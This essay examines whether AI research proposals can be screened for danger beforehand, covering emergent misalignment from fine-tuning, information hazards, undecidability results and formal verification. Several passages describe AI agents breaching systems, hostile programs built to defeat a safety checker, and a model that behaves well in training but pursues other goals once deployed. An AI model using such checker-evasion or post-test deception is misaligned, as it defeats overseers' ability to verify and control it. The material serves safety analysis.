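# Can AI research be screened for danger before it is carried out?

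## What would a screen of AI research have to predict?

Advance screening means judging whether research is dangerous before anyone carries it out. A person, committee or computer program reads a proposal and approves it, refuses it, or refers it to someone with more time or knowledge. Ethics boards have long screened proposals for medical experiments this way, but the practice is newer in AI research. Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), a white paper from a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and civil-society groups, urged research leaders to consider harmful consequences as early as the first sketch of an idea. It also noted that universities generally had no process for this beyond their ethics boards.

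*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) distinguishes risk evaluation, the ability to track and forecast how much risk a given advance in AI involves, from capability restraint, the ability to hold the advance back when safety requires it. Screening needs both, because refusing a project protects people only if the refusal is obeyed. But the forecast comes first, and it is far from obvious that anyone can make it.

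### One proposal, three predictions

Suppose a graduate student proposes to fine-tune a language model on a few thousand programming examples. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce more text, and fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. The student wants to know whether the model will write better code afterwards, and nothing in the proposal looks alarming.

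A screener would want to know how the resulting model will behave, and not only when it writes code. The same model will also answer medical questions, comment on people's plans, and run commands if somebody connects it to a computer. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on code with security holes began to behave badly on prompts unrelated to code, an effect now called emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on secure code, or on insecure code framed as teaching material, did not have this effect. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) define a formal prediction task. A forecaster receives a model, a dataset and the name of one failure, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and must give the probability that fine-tuning will meaningfully increase that failure. The task covers sixteen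 failures, and the researchers measure each with 200 multiple-choice questions, which they describe as a proxy for how a model behaves in open conversation. Even a perfect score would therefore leave much of the model's behaviour unpredicted.

Predicting what an experiment will find is different from predicting how the resulting model will behave. A finding is a statement based on a limited number of measurements, for instance that the fine-tuned model solves eight per cent more problems on a certain test. The student could forecast that figure exactly without knowing how the model will treat a user in distress. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, study only forecasts of findings. The forecaster reads descriptions of two research ideas, such as two methods of jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety training), and predicts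 which will do better on a set of standard tests. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) poses the same problem with pairs of ideas from public leaderboards. Neither work is about danger, but the jailbreaking example shows why a screener would care about findings. Anyone who reads about a jailbreak that works can use it, and a proposal may read the same whether or not the jailbreak will work.

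Finally, a screen would have to predict what other people will do with the finding. Suppose the student discovers that a small, cheap dataset makes a small model much better at spotting security holes. A software company could use this method to repair its products, and a criminal could use it to break into them. The screener can't tell from the model or its test score which will happen more. Partnership on AI calls such effects downstream consequences, and points out that the difficulty of predicting them depends on how far the research is from its use. A new version of gradient descent, the basic procedure by which neural networks learn, is so far from any application that it has too many possible consequences to list. Research on predicting people's social or economic behaviour has far fewer obvious uses, many of them high-stakes, and a reviewer can at least list them.

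### Where the harm comes from

The three predictions matter to different degrees because research can do harm by different routes.

Some research causes harm while it is still under way. This risk matters much more now that there are AI agents, meaning language models that can take actions on a computer by themselves. According to Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google breached hundreds of corporate and government systems in 2026, and some of that year's breaches began in the companies' own tests. *Prioritizing Safeguarding Over Autonomy* (Tang, Jin and colleagues, 2024), which covers agents in laboratory science, distinguishes users who intend harm from agents that take a dangerous step during a harmless task, such as producing a hazardous by-product. The paper adds that a malicious user can divide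 a harmful goal into innocuous parts and request each one separately. A screen that reads one proposal at a time could miss that goal.

To foresee harm of this sort, the screener needs to know what the program will do where the researchers run it, not how others will later use the results. The screener can also reduce how much has to be predicted by limiting what the program is able to do. If the student's model has no network connection, it cannot break into a company's servers, and the screener no longer has to predict whether it would try. American ethics boards are not well placed to make such checks. Partnership on AI notes that they generally consider only risks to a study's participants, and that much privately funded AI research never comes before them.

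A released system can also do harm in settings the researcher didn't choose, so the screener has to predict what users will ask of the program as well as what it will do. How much the screener must foresee depends on the form of release. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist, told the Harvard Gazette that developers who control all access to a model can surround it with filters and monitor its users, whereas open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are hard to safeguard at all. If the student keeps the model behind a monitored service, some wrong predictions can still be corrected, but nobody can take the model back once it has been downloaded.

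The remaining route to harm is through published knowledge. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He separates data hazards, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, from idea hazards, where the general idea is enough for a competent reader to work out the details. Sometimes just showing that something is possible makes others more likely to succeed at it. To screen for these hazards, the screener has to predict what the experiment will find and what others will do with it. The behaviour of the student's own model hardly matters, because the published method would remain available even if the student deleted the model. Safety research can carry the same risk. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that methods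 for drawing more dangerous capabilities out of a system, as opposed to testing for them, could be sensitive to share. Refusing a proposal is also risky, because, as Bostrom observes, an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that it is worth having.

### Counting a screen's mistakes

Suppose that ten out of a hundred proposals would be dangerous if carried out, so the base rate of danger is 10 per cent. A screen approves 83 proposals and flags the other 17, either refusing or referring them. The flagged proposals include eight dangerous ones and nine harmless ones, which are false alarms. The two dangerous proposals it approves are misses. The screen's sensitivity, the share of dangerous proposals it flags, is eight out of ten, or 80 per cent. Its specificity, the share of harmless proposals it approves, is 81 out of 90, or 90 per cent.

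A screen abstains when it refers a proposal to a slower or more expensive check instead of deciding. Abstention is useful in moderation. A screen that refers every proposal misses no dangerous ones, but it also decides nothing, so a sensitivity figure means little unless the number of referrals is reported with it.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can mislead badly. In the test set of Chen and colleagues, about 22 per cent of the cases are positive, meaning the bad behaviour increased after training. A forecaster that always answers "no" is therefore right about 78 per cent of the time but catches none of the positive cases. To correct for this, the researchers also score forecasters on a resampled set that is half positive and half negative. A real screener must take proposals as they come, and the rarer the dangerous ones are, the larger the share of its flags that fall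 on harmless work.

Partnership on AI describes the harm that both kinds of error can do. Reviewers may misjudge harmless and possibly valuable research and reject it unfairly. Researchers who believe that a review has covered every risk may also be less careful than they would have been without one, which would make an overlooked danger worse. The number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one miss depends on how bad a miss could be and can't be calculated from a formula.

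### Three meanings of "unpredictable"

People who doubt that screening can work often say that research is unpredictable. This can mean at least three things, which call for different responses.

Something is unpredictable in principle if no method could give the answer in advance, however much data and computing power it had. Establishing this requires an argument from logic or philosophy, not just a long list of failed forecasts.

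An outcome is unpredictable in practice if a method for predicting it exists but takes too many resources or gives an answer too late. In fine-tuning, for example, anyone with the same starting model, examples, settings and random numbers could in theory calculate exactly what the student's finished model will be. But doing that calculation means training the model, which is the act the screener was supposed to judge beforehand. A less demanding calculation that comes close enough would help, perhaps with a smaller model or inside a sealed test environment.

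Some outcomes are predictable even though nobody has predicted them yet. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* states that people often discover unexpected capabilities and tendencies after a system's development and deployment. That is a fair description of the record, but it does not show that nobody could have predicted these discoveries. Wen and colleagues call predicting the outcome of an experiment without running it "a seemingly impossible task". The leading general-purpose models they tried did no better than guessing, even with a tool for searching earlier papers, but a model they trained specially on past results did clearly better than chance. If they had tested only the general-purpose models, their results would have looked like evidence that experiments are unpredictable.

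### What counts as dangerous research?

All this counting assumes that someone can tell, at least in hindsight, which proposals were dangerous. Partnership on AI reports that the AI community has no consensus on what makes research risky.

Some hold that anything that speeds up general capability, the power of AI systems across many kinds of task, is dangerous for that reason alone. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, puts the odds of an AI takeover at roughly even if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can, and thinks the world should probably slow down now. If he is right, a result that brings more powerful systems closer can do harm even when everyone who uses it means well, because it shortens the time left to make those systems safe.

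Several drafts turn this view into rules. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting dangerous advances in capability while keeping today's safe applications available. Article VIII of the draft treaty restricts improvements to the methods for building the most advanced models, where these would raise capability or efficiency; decentralised training and training on consumer hardware; work on kinds of AI other than machine learning; and advances in how AI chips are designed and made. An international body would class each restricted activity as either controlled, meaning it could go ahead under monitoring, or banned, and could reclassify activities as conditions change.

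A screen for work that advances general AI capabilities would flag almost the whole field. The problem came up in 2018 under *HLAI 2018 Field Report*, a post on the forum LessWrong about a conference on human-level AI. The post's author wanted researchers to have somewhere to take ideas that they themselves thought dangerous. The writer of the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, asked what would count as dangerous. It could not be all work that helps general AI more than it helps long-term safety, the writer said, "since that's almost all AI research", and it felt wrong to call such work dangerous given how much good it might do. A questionnaire in *Representation Engineering* (2023) asks whether a paper hastens general capabilities. Its list of general goals includes prediction, classification, efficiency, reasoning, planning and following clear instructions, and almost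 all AI papers help with at least one of these.

The reply is a stronger argument against a screen than against the view itself. A very large category of research can still be harmful, but if nearly every proposal is dangerous by definition, a screen can't separate the dangerous ones from the rest. Others in the 2018 discussion proposed narrower criteria. One commenter agreed that calling 99.9 per cent of AI research dangerous was no use, and singled out work on self-improving AI and anything that greatly shortens the time to general AI. The post's author would have drawn the line at a working method of recursive self-improvement, in which a system keeps making itself better, and compared most of the conference's research to the study of mortar, which affects a bridge's safety only indirectly. Almost no research crossed that line in 2018, but more would now. Christiano expects much faster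 gains within a year or two as AI systems begin to automate AI research.

A screener also cannot approve work just because it is labeled safety research. *Safetywashing* (2024) points out that people tend to label work as safety-relevant because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher released it, and that grant applicants have a reason to present capability work as safety research. It adds that scores on some safety tests rise along with general capability.

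Another approach defines danger by the size of the harm. Casper and his co-authors count an AI-enabled terrorist incident as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, which is similar to the thresholds in some laws on advanced AI. Such a threshold is far easier to apply after an event than before it. To apply it to the student's proposal, a screener would have to predict how the model would behave, what the experiment would find and what strangers would do, and then estimate the harm.

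A list of forbidden subjects only partly avoids the problem, even though anyone can check a proposal against it. Whether the student's fine-tuning method, tried on one of the most advanced models, falls under *Article VIII* depends on whether it would improve the model's capabilities, which is what the student proposes to find out. The features on Partnership on AI's own list, such as making an activity vastly more scalable, enabling the impersonation of humans, or departing radically from the usual designs, are only grounds for extra scrutiny, which in a screen would mean "refer".

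The people most worried about capability do not start from single proposals. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), which restates the agreement by Scher and colleagues from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, begins with thresholds on large training runs, above which training is monitored or prohibited. An inspector can check the size of a training run without forecasting what any experiment will find. If the danger lies in the pace of the whole field, limiting training runs is a more natural way to slow it than screening the student's proposal, which on its own changes the pace very little.

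## Can one program decide whether another program is safe?

No program can examine every possible program and correctly sort the safe ones from the unsafe ones. This theorem follows from a result that the mathematician Alan Turing proved in 1936. Its proof is short enough to give in full and shows that the theorem is narrower than many people who cite it suppose.

### The halting problem

A program that adds two numbers and prints the sum will finish, but a program that keeps adding 1 to a number, with no instruction to stop, will run forever. The halting problem is the problem of determining whether a given program will ever finish on a given input. Turing showed that this problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly in finite time for every program and input.

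Suppose someone claims to have written a halting checker. It takes the code of any program, together with any input, and always gives the correct answer, either "halts" or "runs forever". Code is only text, so a program can take code as its input, including its own. With the checker in hand, anyone could write this program:

```
Contrary(code):
    if the checker answers "halts" for this code run on itself:
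        loop forever
    otherwise:
        stop
```

When Contrary runs on its own code, it loops forever if the checker outputs "halts" and stops if the checker outputs "runs forever". The checker is wrong either way. The same argument applies to any checker, so none can be right in every case.

*A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) reaches the same conclusion without having a program examine itself. It starts from Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for a general method of telling whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Mathematicians have proved that no such method exists. A program can try whole numbers one after another and stop when it finds a solution. A halting checker could tell whether that program ever stops, and therefore whether the equation has a solution. So a halting checker can't exist either.

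One half of the halting problem is easy, because running a program until it halts confirms that it halts. Running a program cannot confirm that it never halts, since one that has been running for a year might stop in the next second. No other procedure can confirm this for every program that runs forever. If one could, running it alongside the program and waiting for either to finish would reveal whether any program halts, and a halting checker of that kind is impossible.

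### From halting to harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied Turing's result to harm. Imagine a harm checker that takes any program and input and correctly answers whether running them would hurt people. Suppose also that the programming language has an instruction that certainly does hurt people. To find out whether some program T halts on input I, write:

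```
HaltThenHarm:
    run T on I, sealed off from the outside world
    perform the harmful act
```

The first line can't hurt anyone, because T runs in isolation. The computer reaches the second line only if the first line finishes. So HaltThenHarm is harmful exactly when T halts, and we could use the harm checker to find out whether T halts. The same construction works for every T and every I. A harm checker that was right about every program would therefore also work as a halting checker, which cannot exist.

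Turing's theorem rules out every method of deciding, for all programs, whether they are safe, so the limit applies however the harm checker works. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026), a note that treats that year's breach of the model-sharing site Hugging Face and OpenAI's mathematical proofs in one framework, considers whether a system trained on every known exploit could overcome this limit. It couldn't, but it could still be very useful, because a single working exploit is enough to show that a program is unsafe.

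The argument also applies to properties other than harm. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that every non-trivial property of what a program computes is undecidable, where "non-trivial" means that some programs have the property and others lack it. Suppose that a program that runs forever and does nothing lacks the property. (If it has the property, the same argument works for the opposite property.) Let Q be any program that has the property. We can then write a new program that first runs T on I without producing any output and then behaves exactly like Q. The new program has the property if T halts and lacks it if T runs forever, so a checker for the property would again solve the halting problem. Alfonseca and colleagues list some questions that look simple but are undecidable by this theorem, such as whether a program accepts only one input, as a password checker should.

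Rice's theorem applies to what programs do, not to their text. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the example of whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, which anyone can settle by counting. Similarly, a checker can always tell whether a program contains an instruction to delete files, but it can't always tell whether the program will ever reach that instruction.

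### Containment and alignment

Alfonseca and colleagues infer from the harm theorem that total containment of a superintelligent machine, one far more intelligent than the best human minds, is impossible. They call such a machine containable if some control strategy blocks its actions whenever there is reason to predict harm and allows them otherwise. They assume that the machine could run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world. It might therefore run HaltThenHarm, and no algorithm can decide in every case whether that program will cause harm. They concede, however, that approximate methods might make the error rate arbitrarily small.

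*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, objects that engineers work with particular programs and never need to decide whether every possible program is safe. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is predictable. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. The response also rejects the assumption that a superintelligence must be able to run arbitrary programs. Designers could build a system that does not run them, and it could still surpass people at everything they routinely do. People with pencil and paper can also carry out any computation, but hardly anyone calls them unpredictable in principle for that reason.

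CSER is right that the theorem rules out a checker for all programs but leaves open whether a particular system, however intelligent, could be proved safe. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* overlooks this when it argues from Turing's result, and from Kurt Gödel's theorem that rich formal systems contain truths they cannot prove, that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave unpredictably. Undecidability is a property of a question about infinitely many programs, not of any single program. For a single program, either "safe" or "unsafe" is correct, and a one-line program that prints the correct word answers the question, but the difficulty is knowing which word to print. CSER adds that a program can be predictable in principle and still be too complex for anyone to predict, which it considers a great potential source of risk.

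*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this result for alignment, meaning whether a system does what its designers intended. The proof sets aside the problem of stating what people want by assuming that a "judge" program can already tell whether any given output is acceptable for a given input. Even then, no verifier can determine for every AI model whether all its outputs would be acceptable. The counterexample is a model that runs a copy of the verifier on the model's own code. It produces an unacceptable output if the verdict is "aligned" and only acceptable outputs if the verdict is "misaligned".

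The same paper describes a case in which the question is decidable. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and similar operations for each input, so it always finishes. If its input has L bits, a verifier could in theory run the network on all 2^L possible inputs and pass every output to the judge. This is infeasible in practice, because a text prompt of only 40 characters, at eight bits each, allows 2^320 possibilities, or about 2 followed by 96 zeros. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a filter that runs the judge on each output as the network produces it and substitutes a harmless reply if the output fails.

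The guarantee can fail when a system runs in a loop. A single call to a language model finishes because developers cap the length of its reply, but an agent that calls the model repeatedly until a task is complete may never finish. A counter that stops the whole system after a set number of steps makes it decidable again whether the system is aligned. But Melo and colleagues state that a system certain to halt may still be misaligned, and that designers can just as easily build a system whose misalignment is provable.

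### Catching violations and clearing programs

In the November 2026 preprint *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle works out what a checker can still do. In the preprint's scenario, an AI assistant writes small programs, and a gatekeeper must decide from the code whether each one may run. One rule is that a program must never perform a forbidden operation, which Pérez-Acle represents as opening a safe. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for permitted programs and another for forbidden ones, and every verdict must rest on a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a machine can check.

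For the rule about the safe, a complete rulebook of violations is possible, but a complete rulebook of safe programs is not. If a program opens the safe at step 5,000, the number 5,000 is a certificate of the violation, and the gatekeeper can check it by running the program for that many steps. Running a program for long enough will expose any violation. A complete rulebook of safe programs would have to provide a certificate for every version of HaltThenHarm in which T runs forever, and there is no general way to confirm that a program runs forever.

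Other rules are harder to check, because neither compliance nor violation can always be confirmed. Suppose that a program must publish the same report whichever of two secret memos it receives. Two reports that match so far may differ on the next line, so nobody can confirm in general that the secret is safe. Nobody can always confirm a leak either, because if one run has published a line and the other has published nothing, the second may only be slower. The same problem applies to a rule that every customer must eventually get an answer.

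Pérez-Acle shows that a machine can confirm a program's compliance with a rule about visible behaviour exactly when a finite record of the program's actions is enough to establish compliance and nothing the program does later can undo it. "Publishes a signed statement before acting" meets this test, but "never opens the safe" does not. People who write rules for AI agents can sometimes apply this by requiring a visible act instead of permanently forbidding one.

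Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes, as 8 is 3 + 5. Nobody has proved it or found an exception, although mathematicians have checked every even number up to 4 × 10^18. A program could go through these numbers in order, look for two primes that add up to each, and open the safe if it finds a number with no such pair. The code would be only a few lines long and easy to understand. Yet the program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, so a gatekeeper who could certify it would have settled the conjecture.

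Pérez-Acle ran this program under tests ranging from ten to a million steps, and it passed them all. A second program, built in the same way on the false claim that every square is below one million, failed at step 1,001. Such tests can detect only failures that occur before they end. A proof of Goldbach's conjecture would show that the first program is safe, so the example illustrates how hard a single safety question can be, but not undecidability, which concerns all such questions together.

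### What a time limit changes

Real computers don't run programs forever, so a gatekeeper can ask the easier question of whether a program will open the safe within T steps. Safety within that limit is decidable, because the gatekeeper can run the program for T steps in a sandbox, a sealed environment where the forbidden operation has no effect, and see whether it tries to open the safe.

For many programs, reading the code can give the answer sooner, but no checker can be both faster than the sandbox on every program and always right. Pérez-Acle proves this with a relative of Contrary that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the verdict predicts. For example, if the limit is 1,024 steps and the checker simulates the first 512 steps of any program before giving its verdict, the program gets the verdict "permitted" and then opens the safe at step 515, well within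 the limit. A checker can avoid this only by using up roughly the whole limit itself, so that the program has no time left to contradict it.

The same reasoning answers the objection that real machines fall outside Turing's theorem because their memory is finite. A program that uses m bits of memory can be in at most 2^m different states, so after that many steps it must have repeated one, and from then on it loops. If it hasn't opened the safe by then, it never will. Running the program that long is a valid test, but for just 100 bits it could take 2^100 steps, or about 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second. A checker that is always right about such programs must also have more memory than they do, give or take a fixed amount. Melo and colleagues similarly point out that checking one computer takes a much larger one, which would then need a still larger one to check it.

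The time-limit result gives screeners a reason to test a program in a sandbox rather than try to predict everything it will do from its code. It also makes the sandbox's security very important, because a test that leaks, as some of the AI companies' own tests did in 2026, does the harm it was meant to detect.

### Random programs and hostile programs

A theorem about every possible program may matter little for the programs a gatekeeper actually meets. To see how often the difficulty arises by chance, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. Of these, 1.6 per cent were unsafe. He then tested each program by running it for a fixed number of steps, and counted the unsafe ones that the test wrongly permitted.

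| Length of the test | Unsafe programs wrongly permitted |
|---|---|
| 8 steps | from none of the shortest programs to 30.2% of the longest |
| 16 steps | up to 2.9% |
| 32 steps | up to 0.2% |
| 64 steps | two programs in the whole sample |
| 128 steps or more | none |

Most of the unsafe programs broke the rules early, with a median first violation between the second and sixth step. In a separate run through all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions, methods that give a verdict only when they have certain evidence decided whether the program was safe in 98.2 per cent of cases and made no mistakes. Compliance with the secrecy rule was harder to test. However long the test ran, it wrongly rejected up to 0.37 per cent of compliant programs at some lengths, because those programs published the same endless report at different speeds in their two runs.

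The results were very different when the programs were written to defeat the checker. Pérez-Acle tested eight checkers, each against a hostile program built from that checker's own code, at eight time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran the program for the whole limit was right every time. The other seven were wrong every time, including one that ran the program for half the limit, one that searched the code for the forbidden instruction, and one that rejected everything.

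Both experiments are limited evidence about AI. The random programs are tiny strings of instructions that no engineer would write, and Pérez-Acle warns that the rates would change with a different mix. Still, the experiments show that the impossibility proof gives no estimate of how often a screen will fail. Alfonseca and colleagues similarly concede that people run billions of programs without any guarantee of safety and are confident, for all practical purposes, that none is about to start a nuclear war. But they doubt that this confidence would carry over to a superintelligence.

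The hostile programs matter because a criminal has a reason to get code past a checker, and an AI agent pursuing a goal its overseers would reject might have one too. Melo and colleagues note that, in theory, a large model could do what its designers want throughout training and then pursue something else once in use. A fixed test would miss this because the change comes after the test ends, just as a test of 512 steps misses an act at step 515. Keeping the checker's code secret would block these exact hostile programs, which need a copy of it, but an author who can submit many programs and see the verdicts could still learn a good deal about the checker.

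The arbitrarily small error rate that Alfonseca and colleagues describe has to be an average over some collection of programs. Pérez-Acle shows that a checker cannot use random choices to achieve the same reliability on each individual program. If a randomised checker were right at least two times in three on every program, someone could convert it into an ordinary checker that was always right, which is impossible.

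### Three ways to escape, and their price

A screen is sound if it never approves anything dangerous, even if it refuses or refers safe work. These theorems rule out a sound screen only if it must also approve every safe program.

The simplest way around the problem is to let the gatekeeper abstain on some programs. Pérez-Acle observes that it needs only a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and no forbidden ones. The list may include or omit any other safe program. If the gatekeeper only has to admit programs that load a number and return it, the list is trivial. A more useful example is the verifier in the Linux kernel, which admits an extension program only if it can prove the program safe.

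A rule that never admits an unsafe program also rejects some safe ones. Pérez-Acle measured this on tiny machines whose safety he could determine exactly. The crudest such rule, which admits a machine only if the forbidden operation appears nowhere in it, admitted 71.9 per cent of the safe machines with three states but only 47.3 per cent of those with five. More sophisticated rules could do better on machines this small, but the figures illustrate how a simple rule rejects a larger share of safe machines as the machines get more complicated.

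Under proof-carrying code, whoever submits a program must also submit a proof that it obeys the rules. Finding the proof may take years, but the gatekeeper only has to check it, which is a mechanical task that always finishes. Some safe programs will never have a proof that a given checker accepts. One such program searches for a proof of its own safety that the checker would accept, and breaks the rules if it finds one. A sound checker can never accept such a proof, so the program never breaks the rules and is in fact safe. Pérez-Acle built such programs for four checkers, and each was less than a thousand characters longer than its checker.

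Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves a related limit. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. For any fixed sound verifier, there is a threshold of complexity above which it cannot certify instances that comply, however much computing power it has. Hasan treats this as a reason to ask for proofs case by case instead of expecting one verifier to cover everything. In practice the omissions may be tolerable, because a developer whose harmless program fails the check can often rewrite it in a form that passes, and few people have any use for a program that searches for its own certificate.

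The remaining option is to restrict what programs can do. Melo's step counter does this, as does the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, which charges each transaction for its computation and stops it when the payment runs out. A runtime monitor intercepts a forbidden operation when the program attempts it, so nobody has to predict whether it will. These restrictions all make programs less useful, because a long calculation may stop before it finishes and a monitor can interrupt a task halfway through.

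### The case for proofs of AI safety

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification. Engineers have used it for train scheduling, and CSER cites the verification of an operating system as a success. Some researchers want to do the same for AI. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue that provably safe systems are the only path to controllable general AI, and Melo and colleagues agree.

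Melo and colleagues argue that testing is weak because it covers only the inputs somebody thought to try, whereas a proof covers every possible input. Training a model on human feedback improves its behaviour, but the improvement depends on the training data and may not extend to unfamiliar inputs. Because the undecidability results imply that nobody can verify an arbitrary model after it is built, they conclude that designers should start from components with proven properties and combine them only in ways that preserve those properties.

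Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that this could work for the systems that matter most. They argue that verification succeeds on restricted programs with restricted inputs, but a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change needs the state of the world as input. Gumbau Mezquita argues that no method can at once be infallible, cover every safe system and finish in a reasonable time. He objects that Melo's restriction to halting machines provides a guarantee for one fixed configuration at one moment, whereas a general AI might rewrite itself. No algorithm can tell in every case whether a safety property will still hold after the next rewrite. If a supervising AI did the checking, the same question would arise about the supervisor.

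This objection succeeds against a promise that a system will stay safe permanently while changing itself without limit. It is much weaker against a screener who checks every new version afresh and holds back any that lacks a proof of safety. Such a screener will hold back some safe versions and delay others, which might be commercially expensive but is logically possible.

A more serious difficulty is specifying what to prove. Melo and colleagues assume a judge that recognises acceptable outputs, and they admit that defining this judge is the main practical problem. Nobody has a formal definition of "does not manipulate the user" that a proof could use. Proofs can be valuable for narrow rules, such as "never opens a network connection", and they are best suited to the software around a model, which people write line by line. Melo's paper is theoretical and includes no verified language model.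 The advocates have a sound argument that proofs would be better than tests where both are available, but they have yet to show that proofs are available for the behaviour people worry about most.

### From programs to proposals

In the theorems, danger is an event inside a computer. Alfonseca and colleagues assume an explicit instruction that harms humans, and Pérez-Acle notes that his forbidden operation is a specified event and "not a model of harm". In practice, the same operation can be harmless or disastrous depending on the circumstances. Sending an email does no harm if it is an invitation, but can do great harm if it contains working instructions for a weapon and the reader intends to use them.

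The theorems also assume that the code exists. Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper knows the exact rule, can read the whole program, and has unlimited time. The screener of a research proposal has none of these advantages. The student with the fine-tuning proposal can name the starting model and describe the data, but the finished model doesn't exist yet. The cost of training and whatever the proposal leaves out prevent the screener from knowing how the model will behave. The halting problem is not the obstacle, because training normally ends after a set number of steps.

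A proposal could include complete code and ask to run it with no time limit. Since that code might be HaltThenHarm, no screen can be right about every conceivable proposal. But a screen could refer all requests for unlimited running time to a human reviewer with little loss, because hardly any experiment needs it. For ordinary proposals, the theorems are a reason to require a time limit, a sealed environment and a rule that a machine can check. They are also a reason to distrust any claim that a checker, including a learned classifier of proposals, is fast, never abstains and is never wrong.

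They give no reason to think that the student's experiment is unpredictable. The experiment's result would be knowledge that nobody has yet, and the philosopher Karl Popper argued separately that such knowledge cannot be predicted.

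## Is the growth of knowledge unpredictable in principle?

In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, Popper claimed to refute historicism, the belief that history follows laws from which a scientist can work out its next stages. Karl Marx, for example, thought he had worked out the end of capitalism this way. Popper's refutation was meant to be strictly logical, and it rested on the claim that nobody can predict what people will come to know. That includes the results of experiments, so the argument seems to count against screening research too.

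### Popper's argument

*Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post that quotes the preface at length, sets out the argument in five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of human history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of human history.
4. Therefore no scientific theory of historical development can serve as a basis for historical prediction.
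5. Therefore the basic aim of historicism is misconceived.

Few people would dispute the first step, which McDonough (2021) illustrates with antibiotics in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*. He illustrates the third step with Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation from the resources and population trends of his day but could not have known how much more food later generations would learn to grow.

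The argument depends on the second step. Popper found it convincing in itself, because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". If somebody in 1957 had known exactly what the internet would be and how it would work, that knowledge would already have existed in 1957. Popper admitted that his remark was not a logical proof.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the remark is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later and don't know now, then nobody knows it now. But it doesn't follow that any such knowledge exists, or that nobody can predict what people will later accept as true. The article compares a professor who tells his class that they can't know the right answers to questions they don't know the answers to. He is correct, but he has given them no reason to think that the exam contains such questions.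 The objection succeeds. The article's author would still bet on many surprises in the next hundred years, but that bet rests on evidence of how often discoveries have surprised people in the past, not on logic.

Popper also limited his conclusion to historical developments that the growth of knowledge may influence. He accepted that a social scientist, such as an economist, can predict that certain developments will take place under certain conditions. This matters for screening because screeners usually ask conditional questions, such as how a model will behave if a student fine-tunes it on a particular dataset. Popper's argument applies more strongly to predictions about what happens after publication. For example, whether a new way of finding security holes helps criminals more than software companies depends partly on what each of them discovers next.

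### Predicting one's own results

Popper said he had a proper proof of the second step, which he published in full only in 1982, in *The Open Universe*. He described it as showing that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. McDonough instead traces the second step to Popper's belief that the world is more like a cloud than a clock, with no fixed order underneath. But the proof Popper describes would also apply in a clockwork world, because it concerns what a predictor can know about itself.

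Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, argues that a computer cannot predict its own complete future state. Its present memory would have to hold both a description of its entire future memory and the instructions for continuing the prediction, but the description alone would fill it. The computer would also have to finish before the future arrives. If its next action depends on its prediction, the calculation stalls when it reaches that action, because it needs a prediction that it has not yet produced.

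In *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (2009), Rummens and Cuypers are not fully convinced by the three arguments Popper gave in 1950, and they think Popper had doubts himself. Two of the arguments concern a predictor's limited information about itself. The third, which draws on Gödel's theorem, concerns whether a computer can predict if it will be able to answer a certain mathematical question about its own information. Rummens and Cuypers reply that an engineer could build a predictor that answers all such questions with an error message, which would be easy to predict.

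They offer a simpler argument that holds even if the predictor has perfect information and unlimited computing power. Suppose a voter must choose 0 or 1 tomorrow, and the predictor must print its forecast today. Call the forecast P and the vote A. The voter sees the forecast and always does the opposite, so A = not-P. The forecast is correct only if P = A, which would require P = not-P, and that is impossible. The argument doesn't depend on free will, because a simple machine could take the voter's place. Syrakos describes a box with a red and a green button, wired so that each button lights the bulb of the other colour. Anyone who presses a button to predict which bulb will light is therefore always wrong.

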